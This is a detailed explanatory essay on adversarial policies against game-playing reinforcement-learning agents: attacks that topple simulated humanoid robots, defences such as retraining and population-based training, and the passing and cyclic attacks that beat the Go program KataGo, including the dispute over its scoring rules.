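In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Gleave gave his best guess at why the kicker falls. A normal keeper's posture helps predict which way it will dive, so the kicker learns to adjust its steps to that posture. When the keeper contorts itself, its posture is far outside the usual range, and the kicker adjusts so much that it loses its balance. *Defending against adversarial policies*, an account of an internship project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggests a related explanation. A robot isn't told which of its inputs describe its own body. If its opponent's posture usually correlates with its own during training, it may learn to use the opponent's posture to keep its balance.

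Both explanations fit the evidence that the robots were not generally unstable. Bansal and colleagues placed a trained sumo wrestler alone in a simulated wind, with the inputs about its opponent set to zero. At the weakest force they tried, it stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for a robot that had only learned to walk. At three times that force, the wrestler averaged 123 steps and the walker 95. The test didn't cover the runner or a kicker, but it shows that self-play had taught at least one of these robots to withstand being pushed.

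Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity of the hidden units in a victim's network while it played a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model to it. They used the model to calculate how likely the activity was when the victim played other opponents. Activity was least likely against the attacker, but only slightly more likely against an opponent moving at random, and such opponents almost never win in You Shall Not Pass. An unfamiliar state is therefore not enough to beat the runner, so the attacker must have found particular unfamiliar states in which the runner acts badly.

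The results with four-legged robots may help explain where such states come from. Gleave and colleagues expected victims to be easier to confuse when the attacker controls more of their input. An attacker in Sumo Ants controls 15 of the numbers its victim observes, while a humanoid attacker controls 24, so the weak results in Sumo Ants fit this expectation. But Gleave acknowledged in the interview that four-legged robots also have a low centre of mass and are harder to topple. Filan suggested separating the two explanations by having a four-legged attacker wrestle a humanoid victim. Gleave agreed this would be interesting, but Bansal and colleagues had not trained any victims for such a match.

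Pavel Czempin and Gleave later described a cleaner test in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. In a game called Simple Push, two agents move around two landmarks, and only one of them, the defender, knows which landmark is the real target. The standard attack failed in this game. Czempin and Gleave then let each agent send one of 50 symbols to the other at every step. The symbols had no effect on movement or rewards, so a perfect player could ignore them. With this channel the attack succeeded, and an attacker playing the defender earned almost twice the return that an ordinary defender had earned in self-play. The attack failed again when there were fewer than 25 symbols.

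This is strong evidence for a flaw in the victim. The added symbols can't change the value of the game, because either side can guarantee its old result by ignoring them. They also can't physically knock either player over, so they harm only a victim that reacts to them when it should not.

### What the rules contributed

The scoring rule clearly influenced what the attackers did. An attacker can lie down without losing in Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass, but not in sumo, so the sumo attackers learned to kneel in a stable position.

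The kneeling does not seem to result from the changed sumo rule, under which a robot that falls untouched loses instead of drawing. The attacker's reward treated a draw as a loss, so falling would have been just as bad for it under the old rule. The change mattered when the victim fell untouched, because it turned some draws into wins for the attacker. Gleave and colleagues say their version allows attacks that work without contact.

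However, the new rule did not make the victim fall. In training, the victim was already penalized for such a fall as if it had lost, so a wrestler that topples over while lunging at a kneeling opponent has failed by the standard it was trained on.

Safe RL Team's results suggest how much this rule can affect the score. In Sumo Humans, their victims won only 7–18% of games against opponents that moved at random or not at all, though Gleave and colleagues found that such opponents won less than 1% of the time. The replication probably kept the old rule, so most of these games ended in a draw when the opponent fell over before the victim reached it. If so, the victims' low win rate makes them look much worse at wrestling than they were.

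Sumo also gives weaker evidence of a hidden flaw than the other humanoid games. Two of the three victims lost more often to some normal opponent than to their attacker, so those attackers revealed no greater weakness than ordinary play had. It is still surprising that they came close to normal opponents while kneeling and not trying to push anyone over. Gleave told Filan that the extra constraints on the attacker in sumo seemed to make the attack less effective. This is plausible, but the attackers' results varied widely between the three victims under the same constraints, so the constraints can't be the only factor.

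The rules also favoured the attackers because, in both games with unequal roles, the reported attackers play the side that wins if nothing happens. Gleave said in the interview that the team tried both roles in the shoot-out early on and concentrated on keepers because they seemed to work a little better. A keeper only has to make the kicker malfunction, whereas a kicker would have to make the keeper malfunction and then get up and score, which is harder to learn. The rule makes it easy to turn a malfunction into a win, but it doesn't explain why the malfunction happens.

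The attackers' reward also differed slightly from the normal opponents'. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes the two as the same sparse reward, but only the attacker earned the full reward for stopping the runner while lying down. A normal blocker trained with the attacker's reward might have learned to beat the runner just as often.

Gleave and colleagues tried something close to this. They took an opponent from the victim's original training and trained it further with the attack method, but it did not improve. Gleave mentioned this result in the interview without giving figures. If it holds generally, changing the reward was not enough to produce the attack, and the attacker also had to start from scratch rather than from an opponent that had learned to stand and fight. Gleave thought the normal opponent and the victim had settled into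 a local equilibrium, in which neither could gain from small changes to its play, even though a very different policy would beat the victim easily.

### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner for another 20 million steps in two ways. In one version, it faced only the attacker. In the other, it faced either the attacker or the normal blocker, chosen at random for each game.

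Both kinds of training cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. (The 87% is from this later version of the paper, a point above the earlier figure.) The runner trained only against the attacker lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. The runner trained against both kept more of that ability, but the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%.

The researchers then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first attacker had, and they also beat the original runner. The first attacker had made the runner fall without touching it, but the new ones lay on the ground and tripped it. Gleave takes this change as a sign that the retrained runner was meaningfully more robust, because it had learned not to be confused by a harmless opponent and an attacker now had to interfere physically.

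This is a real improvement, but the new attackers have a high win rate. The blinded and retrained runners both show that the original runner's failure against the first attacker was avoidable, though neither was shown to do well against every opponent. If a robot on the ground can trip up any runner, even a perfect runner might lose many games, and the value of the game would be low. The experiments prove that the original runner had large regret, but they don't show how far it fell short of the value.

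The internship project continued this contest for more rounds. It trained the runner and attacker in turn, holding one fixed while the other learned, and lengthened the turns as training went on. The attackers learned new tricks, including doing the splits, sitting and jumping, and knocking the runner down with a hand. *Defending against adversarial policies* also reports how often the two robots touched. In one group of matches, the attacker's success depended on the number of contacts, because it won by making the runner trip. In another group, the attacker won without any contact. Counting contacts separates physical obstruction from confusion more directly than a win rate does, and it could be done in any game with simulated bodies.

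The project found cycles in which each policy beat the next, although the weakest win rate in such a cycle was only about 54%. Training the runner against five attackers and the normal blocker together produced runners that were easy to beat. The suggested reason is that the runner had to handle six different opponents with a network no larger than any one of theirs.

### Training against many opponents

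Czempin and Gleave had more success with a larger group of opponents in two simpler games: Simple Push with the added symbols, and Laser Tag, in which two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Victims trained for 25 million steps against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting points, rather than against a single partner. Attackers could train for up to 50 million steps.

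In Laser Tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to outperform victims trained by ordinary self-play, although some of these victims were much harder to beat than others. Training victims against a population of 80 opponents almost doubled the steps attackers needed, but with enough training, attackers still outperformed these victims on average. This defence also took about 80 times as much computing power as self-play, because every opponent needed as much training as the victim.

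In Simple Push, two opponents were enough for the victim to do about as well against a new attacker as a self-play victim did against its normal partner. Adding more opponents made no clear difference. An attacker had to train for at least as long as the victim before it gained an advantage, and even after it trained for twice as long, the advantage was small.

Czempin and Gleave kept the victim's reward the same in both games and changed only its opponents, which made it harder to exploit. This supports the view that the original victims lacked experience with unusual opponents, at least in these two games. The same method may not protect the humanoid robots, which have far more ways to move and to confuse each other. Czempin and Gleave call it an open question how many opponents a more complex game would require.

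### Paying the victim to stay upright

A different proposal is to change the victim's reward. The software company Weights & Biases reran the original code and examined videos of the games. Its article, *Adversarial Policies in Multi-Agent Settings*, suggests that victims might be less vulnerable if they earned an extra reward for keeping their balance, but does not test this.

A reward for balance at every step could help the runner learn which movements make it fall, since a reward given only at the end of the game provides little information about this. But the runner already loses the game if it falls, so it had a reason to stay up. The extra reward can teach it how to react to a curled-up opponent only if it meets one during training. Otherwise, the reward may improve its general balance but gives it no practice at ignoring such an opponent.

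The victims had received such a bonus early in their training. At each step, a humanoid earned 5 points if the centre of its body was above a certain height and lost 5 otherwise. This was part of the dense reward that Bansal and colleagues later phased out. They also trained agents with the dense reward throughout, and these lost to agents trained mainly on the result of the contest. The sumo wrestlers trained this way learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and the goalkeepers learned to stand up but not to defend the goal.

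That experiment kept the whole dense reward, including terms for position and effort, so it does not isolate the effect of the standing bonus. But a short calculation shows that the bonus could do considerable damage by itself. With the discount factor $\gamma = 0.995$, a robot that stands for $t$ steps earns

$$5\left(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{t-1}\right) = 1000\,(1 - \gamma^t).$$

A win at step $t$ adds $1000\gamma^t$, which brings the total to exactly 1,000 regardless of when it comes. A loss or a draw subtracts $1000\gamma^t$, which leaves a total of $1000 - 2000\gamma^t$. Suppose a sumo match ends in a draw after 500 steps. A robot that stood still throughout gets about 837, nearly as much as a winner. If it attacks and the match ends at step 100, it gets 1,000 for winning but about −212 for losing. Attacking gives a higher expected total only if the robot wins at least 87% of the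 time.

Without the bonus, a win at step 100 is worth about 606, a loss about −606 and a draw at step 500 about −82, so a robot should attack if its chance of winning is above 43%. The bonus therefore makes a sensible robot extremely cautious. A smaller bonus would distort its choices less but would also give it less reason to protect its balance.

A single penalty for falling avoids rewarding a robot for just standing. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) trains two humanoids to fight with such a penalty. A robot loses 50 points when it falls and gains 50 when its opponent does. However, the sumo victims already had a similar incentive, since a fall in sumo ends the match.

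Other recent work limits the robot's movements instead of adjusting its reward. *RoboStriker* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to box, reports that self-play with unrestricted movements often collapses because humanoids are physically fragile. Its robots choose from a compact range of learned movements, meant to rule out the extreme actions that make them lose their balance. If the runner falls because it overreacts to a strange posture, this approach addresses the overreaction directly. But an attacker with the same restrictions couldn't adopt some of the strangest postures, so a test that restricts both robots could overstate the victim's robustness.

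*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) combines training with a safety filter, which corrects dangerous actions before the robot carries them out. In a simulated game of attack and defence, it had the highest win rate and the highest rate of safe play of the methods compared. The researchers then had a real four-legged robot play a person for ten rounds in each role, and found evidence that it coped better with unfamiliar opponents than robots trained by the other methods. These rounds were a much less thorough search for weaknesses than the 20 million steps each attacker spent learning to beat a single humanoid.

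## The passing attack on the Go program KataGo and the dispute over its scoring rule

The simulated robots are clumsy even against ordinary opponents, so their defeats might only show that weak agents have strange blind spots. Wang and colleagues attacked a much stronger agent, KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person when it has time to search through possible moves, and at a professional level without search. Their attack beat the version without search almost every time. It got KataGo to end the game early, in positions that Go players would consider won for KataGo but that the computer's scoring rule counted as lost. Many Go players objected that the attack exploited the scoring rule rather than a weakness in KataGo's play.

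### How people and computers score a finished game

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid, and Black goes first. Stones stay in place unless the opponent captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. White gets a bonus, called *komi*, for going second. In the tests on KataGo it was 6.5 points, and the half point rules out ties.

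A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. People usually pass once neither side can gain anything more. The board often still has *dead* stones on it, which their owner could not save if play went on. For example, a lone black stone deep inside White's area is dead, but White does not need to play the moves that would capture it. The players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they either play on until it is clear which stones are dead or ask a referee.

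The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* describes two ways of counting. Territory scoring, which Japanese rules use, counts the empty points a player has surrounded plus the stones they have captured. Area scoring counts the surrounded points plus the points the player's own stones occupy. The two methods usually give the same winner, but they treat dead stones differently. Under territory scoring, a player who puts an extra stone in their own territory loses a point, so capturing dead stones can lower their score. Under area scoring, the extra stone counts as much as the empty point it fills.

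David Wu, who created KataGo, says Go programs learn under area scoring because two programs can capture every dead stone without changing the result, and a computer can then score the board automatically. Wu gives this explanation in *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, writing as lightvector.

The usual rules for this purpose are the Tromp-Taylor rules, which John Tromp sets out in *The game of Go* (2014). A player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that "reaches" only their colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of neighbouring empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour. Nobody judges which stones are dead, so every stone left on the board counts.

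Suppose Black has walled off a corner of 91 empty points with 25 stones. The rest of the board has 23 more black stones, 47 white stones and 175 empty points. Each of these 175 empty points reaches stones of both colours. White passes, and then Black passes.

| Way of counting | Black | White, with komi | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By area, after removing the 23 dead stones | 116 | 251.5 | White wins by 135.5 |
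| Tromp-Taylor | 139 | 53.5 | Black wins by 85.5 |

Because of the scattered stones, White scored none of the 175 empty points, although it could have captured those stones without hurrying. Tromp offers an optional amendment for human players, under which two passes end the game only if both sides agree on which stones to remove. Otherwise, play continues until there are four passes in a row. The tests on KataGo did not use this amendment, which would have given White another turn.

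### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network looks at a position and gives a probability for each possible next move, including a pass, and an estimate of who will win. The search then explores what might follow. It starts from the current position $x$ and steps to the continuation $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, \hat\pi(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x) - 1}}{1 + S(c)}.$$

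Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimate over the positions explored beyond $c$, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the network's probability for that move, $S$ is the number of positions the search has examined from a given point onward, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts this term instead and picks the move with the lowest total, which is the reply that looks worst for KataGo. Each walk ends at a new position, which the network evaluates, or at a finished game, where the rules determine the actual result.

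Each such walk is one *visit*. After a set number of visits, KataGo usually picks one of the moves it has explored most. During training, the network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict the winner of each self-play game. With search switched off, KataGo picks moves directly from the network's probabilities.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network alone plays like a weak professional. With eight visits per move, KataGo would rank among the world's top 500 players, and above about 128 it plays at a superhuman level. People who enter KataGo in serious matches give it millions of visits per move.

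### Games that end too soon

The attacker is a smaller network of the same general design as KataGo's, and it is trained to win. It starts from random play and would lose every game against the finished KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early saved version. They moved it on to a stronger version each time it won more than half of its games. The final attacker beat KataGo's latest network, which was playing without search, in 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%). The attacker's training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single graphics processor, about 0.13% of KataGo's training time, which was at least 15,881 days by the same measure.

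*Pass attack*, a web page from FAR AI, where several of the researchers work, describes a typical game. The attacker claims a corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board. The attacker also places stones in KataGo's area that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo passes before capturing them, the attacker passes too, and the game ends with a count like the one in the table.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it kept playing. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was about to lose by 86, margins within about a point of those in the invented example. The attacker's network predicted the final score with a typical error of about 2 points, compared with 223 for KataGo's. A network of this kind can therefore learn to evaluate these positions,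 although KataGo's had not.

The attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it overwhelmingly. This completes the circular pattern that Wang and colleagues look for, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats a novice, and a novice beats the attacker. However, the attacker planned its moves as if the human were KataGo, which may have handicapped it slightly.

Much cruder opponents also won some games. One that played random legal moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo's latest network without search. An earlier network, also without search, lost every game to this opponent and to one that played random moves anywhere on the board. Random play cannot outwit a professional, so these losses must come from where KataGo stops playing. The trained attacker did more than these crude opponents, however. It won with either colour,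 often by more than 50 points, whereas they usually won only because of komi and almost never as Black.

### What a few visits change

A small amount of search prevents most of the losing passes. If the search tries a pass for KataGo and then a pass for the opponent, it reaches a finished game, and the true result replaces the network's mistaken estimate. With very few visits, the search may never try that pair of moves.

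The attacker also searches, and its win rate depends on how it predicts KataGo's replies. The standard version predicts them from KataGo's network alone, without simulating its search. Against KataGo with 8 visits per move, this version's win rate fell to 15%. Another version uses more computation to simulate KataGo's whole search at each reply. It won 88% of games at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16. By 32 visits, neither version could exploit KataGo.

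The first version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), reported a 54% win rate against KataGo at 64 visits for an attacker with nearly the same amount of training. Wu could not reproduce the losing passes when KataGo used even a little search, and the 2023 version contains the much lower figures given here. The 2023 figures are the ones to rely on, and according to them this attack works only against KataGo at well below its full strength.

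### The objection that KataGo had really won

In the Online Go Server forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One Simple Trick* (2022), the first reply to an example game said that White, played by KataGo, wins. Another participant said the researchers had beaten the server or the ruleset, and compared this to beating a modified KataGo that can never pass and eventually fills in its own territory. Every ruleset on that server includes a step for removing dead stones, so the trick fails there if the players identify the dead stones correctly. Critics elsewhere were harsher, saying that one could equally declare that five stones in a row win the game and then boast of beating KataGo at that.

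The critics were right about human rules, and Wang and colleagues grant that a person might well pass in such a position and consider the game won. But they reject the claims that KataGo was passing out of consideration for human opponents and that it had trained under different rules.

KataGo has optional features for playing people. One makes it more likely to pass when the game seems nearly over, and another proposes which stones are dead. Wang and colleagues switched these features off, and they ran most of their games through a command for matches between programs, which does not support them. When the researchers tried to imitate the attacker by hand, they succeeded only with the first feature switched on. So that feature makes KataGo easier to trick, but the trained attacker succeeded without it.

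The claim about training is more complicated because KataGo's training games used many rulesets, chosen at random, and the network received the current rules as part of its input. Wu estimated privately that a modified form of the Tromp-Taylor rules accounted for "a few %" of the training data. The share rises to 10% or even 20% counting variants whose differences should not matter here. Wang and colleagues say that no other configuration was more common, and they used the same modified rules in their tests.

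The modification to the scoring rule caused the most confusion. When the game ends, the computer removes some dead stones before counting, and at first sight this seems to be what would have saved KataGo. In a Reddit discussion started by the user xutw21, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine argued that this explained the whole attack. On this view, KataGo had learned that it did not need to capture dead stones, and the researchers then tested it under rules that required it to.

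But the modified rules remove stones only from *pass-alive* territory. Under KataGo's rules, a group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed every turn. Territory is pass-alive only if all the groups around it are pass-alive and at most one point in it touches none of them. This covers small, tightly enclosed areas, but KataGo's areas in the lost games were large and loosely held. KataGo could easily have defended them, but the attacker could have captured everything if KataGo had kept passing. The dead stones therefore stay on the board under the training rules too, and KataGo loses.

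After Gleave explained this in the Reddit discussion, Pelrine asked why the attacker's corner counted, since it was not pass-alive either. Gleave answered that it contained no white stones. A single white stone there, even a dead one, would have cancelled the attacker's territory as well, and KataGo would have won by komi. In the example above, one more white stone inside the corner would make the count 54.5 to 48 in White's favour.

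Pelrine accepted that there was evidence of more than a loophole in the rules, and later became a co-author of the paper. Another critic had written that the attack worked only because KataGo had trained under different rules, but withdrew the claim after looking up what "pass-alive" means.

A weaker form of the objection, that KataGo's habit of passing early may come from training under other rules, is harder to dismiss. KataGo also trained under territory scoring, where two passes lead to two cleanup phases instead of ending the game. In the second phase, players get a point for each move as compensation, so they can capture dead stones without lowering their score. An early pass does no harm in those games. The network receives the ruleset as input, but it has to learn all of the rulesets, and a habit that is safe under one may carry over to another. Attacking a program trained only under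 Tromp-Taylor rules would show how much this matters.

Gleave's explanation, in the discussion xutw21 started, is that self-play gets stuck in a narrow range of positions and stops exploring. Wu described a similar problem in ordinary Go in the same discussion. Several strong programs misjudged many lines of an intricate opening called Mi Yuting's flying dagger because self-play had explored too few of them, and experienced human players could exploit this. KataGo copes with the opening only because its developers added training on variations selected by people. That case involves no scoring dispute, so it suggests that self-play can leave such gaps regardless of disagreements over the rules.

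### Whether a flaw that search removes is worth fixing

Some critics accepted all of this and still saw nothing to repair. They argued that the network is meant to suggest moves and the search to catch its mistakes, and that almost nobody runs KataGo with so few visits. Training the network to handle such odd positions might take up capacity that it could use for real games, they said, and a program that always played on to capture every dead stone would annoy its human opponents. One critic called the early passing a success because it is what human users want.

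Tony Wang, the paper's first author, replied that the attack is a genuine exploit of the network and that the network fails in a way it was "trained to avoid". His reply has some merit, because the network learns to imitate the search, and the search can detect that the pass loses. But a participant in the Reddit discussion doubted that a network trained to imitate a search is robust when it plays without one. Positions in which one side has many hopeless stones scattered across the board are also probably rare in training, when both players are strong.

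Gleave conceded that it was fair to criticise the team for testing one component as if it were the whole system. Wu added that calling KataGo "near-superhuman" at 64 visits is justified only for ordinary positions, since a program should need more search in positions unlike those it trained on. But Gleave pointed out that some programs on a public Go server play without search and still beat strong players. A moderator of the Online Go Server recalled a cheat who used several accounts to trick a program into passing too early. The moderator took the affected programs offline until their owners fixed the problem, which was fairly easy. The moderator withheld the technical details, so it may have been a different trick, but the case shows that people look for ways to exploit early passes.

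This part of the dispute is about which opponents and settings matter in practice. The critics have the better argument about KataGo as most people use it, but they do not show that the network plays correctly.

### Where the loss comes from

The attacker's reward is not to blame, because it rewarded only winning. The attack does depend on the scoring rule, since the attacker would lose by a wide margin if the players had to agree on which stones were dead. But the Tromp-Taylor rules were among those KataGo trained under, its input indicated that they applied, and its training would have scored the same final position as a loss. KataGo therefore failed by its own standard, unlike a program that learned ordinary chess and then lost because of a newly imposed 40-move limit. The victim's training reward is at fault at most for mixing rulesets, which made early passes harmless in some of the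 games.

KataGo also did worse than perfect play guarantees. A perfect player that takes each colour equally often wins at least half of its games against any opponent. KataGo without search lost with both colours and won about one game in a thousand.

The network still appears to have a real but limited vulnerability, in that it passes too early under the rules in force. The attack is not evidence that the network incorrectly evaluates which stones could survive, since the stones left on the board are dead by human standards.

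### Banning the early pass

To check that passing was the cause, Wang and colleagues changed KataGo to set the probability of a pass to zero after its search. It can then pass only when it has no legal moves or when its only legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory. They also prevented it from playing inside that territory, because it might otherwise fill in its own safe areas until the opponent could capture them.

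The attacker then lost all 1,600 of its games. This settles what caused KataGo's earlier losses. It also shows that KataGo's regret against this attacker was close to the maximum, because the same network with one extra restriction won every game. The average game grew from 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a professional game. Human opponents would find it tedious to keep playing long after the game was decided. The ban also relies on an algorithm specific to Go, and there may be no known equivalent for other games.

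The ban created a new weakness, because passing is sometimes the right move. In a position called *seki*, opposing groups share the same few empty points, and whoever plays there first lets the other side capture, so neither player should. Wang and colleagues show a game in which KataGo, as Black, is ahead and the only unsettled area is a seki with two such points. With 128 visits and no ban, KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. With the ban, it has to move and plays on one of the two points. White takes the other, captures the black stones and wins by 25.5 points.

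Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that discovered this without being shown it. They started its training from an early KataGo network instead of from random play, and it learned to set up seki positions repeatedly. It beat the KataGo that could not pass but lost to the ordinary one. The loss was due entirely to the restriction that the researchers had added, since the unrestricted program handles the same position correctly. Another attacker trained against the restricted KataGo found a weakness unrelated to passing, and FAR AI's *Early adversarial training* reports that this weakness is much harder to remove.

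## The cyclic attack found once the passing attack was blocked

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains that the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early to force the attacker to learn a more interesting attack. They then trained a new attacker from scratch against the restricted program. The new attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it. This cyclic attack works even when KataGo searches far more than it needs to beat the best human players, and it does not depend on how dead stones are counted.

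### How the attacker captures a ring

When two opposing groups in Go have surrounded each other, the first to run out of neighbouring empty points comes off the board.

The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring. Meanwhile, the attacker builds a looser wall outside the ring, trapping it between two sets of the attacker's stones. KataGo can still save the ring by capturing the group in the middle, which has few empty points left and which the attacker cannot defend. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late, and it loses the whole ring.

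Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, write that an amateur could make the saving capture practically every time.

### Training against a victim that searches

The basic method was the same as for the passing attack. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate KataGo. It could learn something even from its early losses, because it also had to predict details such as who would control each point on the board.

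The attacker's search differs from KataGo's in what it assumes about the opponent. KataGo's search assumes the strongest reply, so there is little point in setting a trap that a good player would avoid. At each position $x$ where the victim is to move, the attacker's search instead draws the next position $c$ from the victim's own network:

$$c \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid x).$$

On its own turns, the attacker chooses moves with the same formula as KataGo, except that its averages and counts leave out unfinished positions where it is the victim's turn. Its estimates therefore reflect the victim's likely moves, so a trap scores well if KataGo's network tends to choose moves that lead into it.

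As in the passing attack, this model leaves out KataGo's search. Simulating it all multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, but a partial simulation can still help. Wang and colleagues examined five games in which the attacker had lost to KataGo from a winning position. When the attacker simulated 100 of KataGo's million visits, it found the right move in three of the five positions, and with 100,000 it found it in all five. The win rates below come from the method that leaves out the search, so an attacker that used more computation might do better.

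The researchers trained the attacker against 28 successively harder opponents. The first eleven were networks playing without search, beginning with an early KataGo network no larger than the attacker's own. The attacker then faced the latest of these networks with search, starting at 2 visits per move and doubling at each stage up to 131,072. To advance, it had to win more than half of its games in the early stages and 75% in the later ones.

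Training the attacker took 2,223 days of compute on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the researchers' estimate for KataGo. The attacker played less than 2% as many games as KataGo had in training, but games against an opponent that searches heavily take a lot of compute. Much of the compute went into small improvements. The attacker already won 65% of its games against the restricted program at 4,096 visits after using 4.7% of KataGo's training compute, and 94% after using 7.6%. Tseng and colleagues later put KataGo's training at 21,681 processor-days, which lowers the attacker's share from 14% to about 10%.

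### Beating KataGo at superhuman strength

Wang and colleagues tested the attacker both with and without the passing ban.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing ban | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Off | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

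The last figure is the least certain because it comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly lie between about 58% and 84%. To finish these games in reasonable time, the researchers split KataGo's search across 1,024 parallel threads, which makes a given number of visits somewhat less effective. Still, 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The games without the ban matter most because they show that the researchers did not create this weakness by restricting KataGo. Unrestricted KataGo won fewer than 3% of games at 4,096 visits, at least 47 percentage points below what perfect play guarantees. Its regret was even larger, since ordinary amateurs can beat this attacker. A novice on the team won by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and a public version of the attacker earned roughly a beginner's rank over more than 2,300 games on an online server.

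The objection to the passing attack does not apply to the cyclic attack. Under both human and computer rules, players remove a captured ring during play, so they don't have to agree at the end on whether it is dead.

KataGo's own estimates also show that it misjudged the position. For most of a typical lost game, it puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the attacker captures the ring. This later estimate contradicts the earlier one under the same rules, before the game is scored. In the passing attack, KataGo's estimate stayed high until the end, and critics could reply that it was right by human standards.

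Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network by comparing its activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The activity was fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but a few parts of the 26th differed sharply. Later training against the attack changed the same parts of the network in a similar way. This links the failure to the ring rather than to the attacker's generally odd play.

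### How far search can help

Searching further ahead often reveals that a ring is in danger. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten positions.

However, those games were against an earlier version of the attacker, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. To avoid losing to the final version, KataGo has to look further ahead. In a sample of 25 games from each matchup, the average number of moves between KataGo's decisive mistake and the capture of the ring rose from 6.4 to 8.4. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits to find a move that would avoid the loss. It chose a losing move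 in all five.

More search makes the cyclic attack harder, but no practical amount prevents it, whereas a little was enough to stop the passing attack.

### Other programs and human attackers

The attacker also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either program. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search kept predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

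People had more success. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had first blamed the passing attack on the rules, studied the attacker's games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on the KGS Go server, and also beat it after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before play begins. A human professional with nine handicap stones would practically always win, even against the strongest computer.

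Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. In the game against KataGo, Pelrine had set up the inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

These games make it hard to attribute the attack's success to unrealistic access. The trained attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, but Pelrine only had to understand the strategy. Anyone who plays a Go program on a public server could try it.

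### The earlier attack on an AlphaZero replica

Timbers and colleagues had earlier attacked a self-taught Go program, a replica of DeepMind's AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo largely follows. Their attacker also used the victim's network to predict its replies, and it too did much better when the victim's search was increased gradually during training. When trained directly against two versions of the program with 800 visits per move, it won roughly 20% and 40% of its games. Its win rate rose to around 90% when training began at one visit per move and increased in steps to 800, though Wang and colleagues read the graph as showing 65% at the full 800 visits.

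The two versions differed in how they had learned to evaluate positions. The version that lost 40% of its games to its attacker was the stronger player, winning about 77% of its games against the other. A developer who chose between them by playing them against each other would have picked the one that was easier to exploit. The difference in losses to the attackers may partly reflect how well each attacker happened to learn, since each result is only a lower bound on how exploitable that version is.

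Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica with 800 visits ranked somewhere between the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human. Their own result is stronger evidence, because KataGo was far beyond human level when it lost. It is also easier to interpret. Timbers and colleagues report win rates but not how their attacker won, so readers cannot tell whether it trapped groups, induced early passes or did something else. Wang and colleagues published their games, which let critics object to the first attack and other players repeat the second.

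### Why the passing attack came first

Both attackers of KataGo had the same reward for winning, so the reward can't explain why they learned different methods. The passing attack was much easier to find, taking less than a hundredth as much training compute as the cyclic attack. Once an attacker wins 99.9% of its games, it can gain almost no reward by learning another method. Blocking the passing attack removed that solution, and training continued until the attacker found the cyclic attack.

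The amount of search changed along with the ban. The passing attacker had trained only against KataGo without search, while the cyclic attacker went on to face heavy search. Even without the ban, an attacker trained against KataGo with more than 32 visits would have had to find something other than early passes. Tseng and colleagues list an early version of the cyclic attacker that beat KataGo without search but did not yet use rings. The additional search may therefore have been as important as the ban.

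The starting point may also have mattered, since the attacker that learned to exploit the ban through seki positions began from an early KataGo network.

Training an attacker reveals one weakness that was easy to reach from where the training started. If critics show that this weakness depends on a disputed rule, they have explained one set of defeats, but the victim may still have other weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack, which is stronger evidence of a real vulnerability, only because they blocked the disputed passing attack and trained again.

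### KataGo's training on rings

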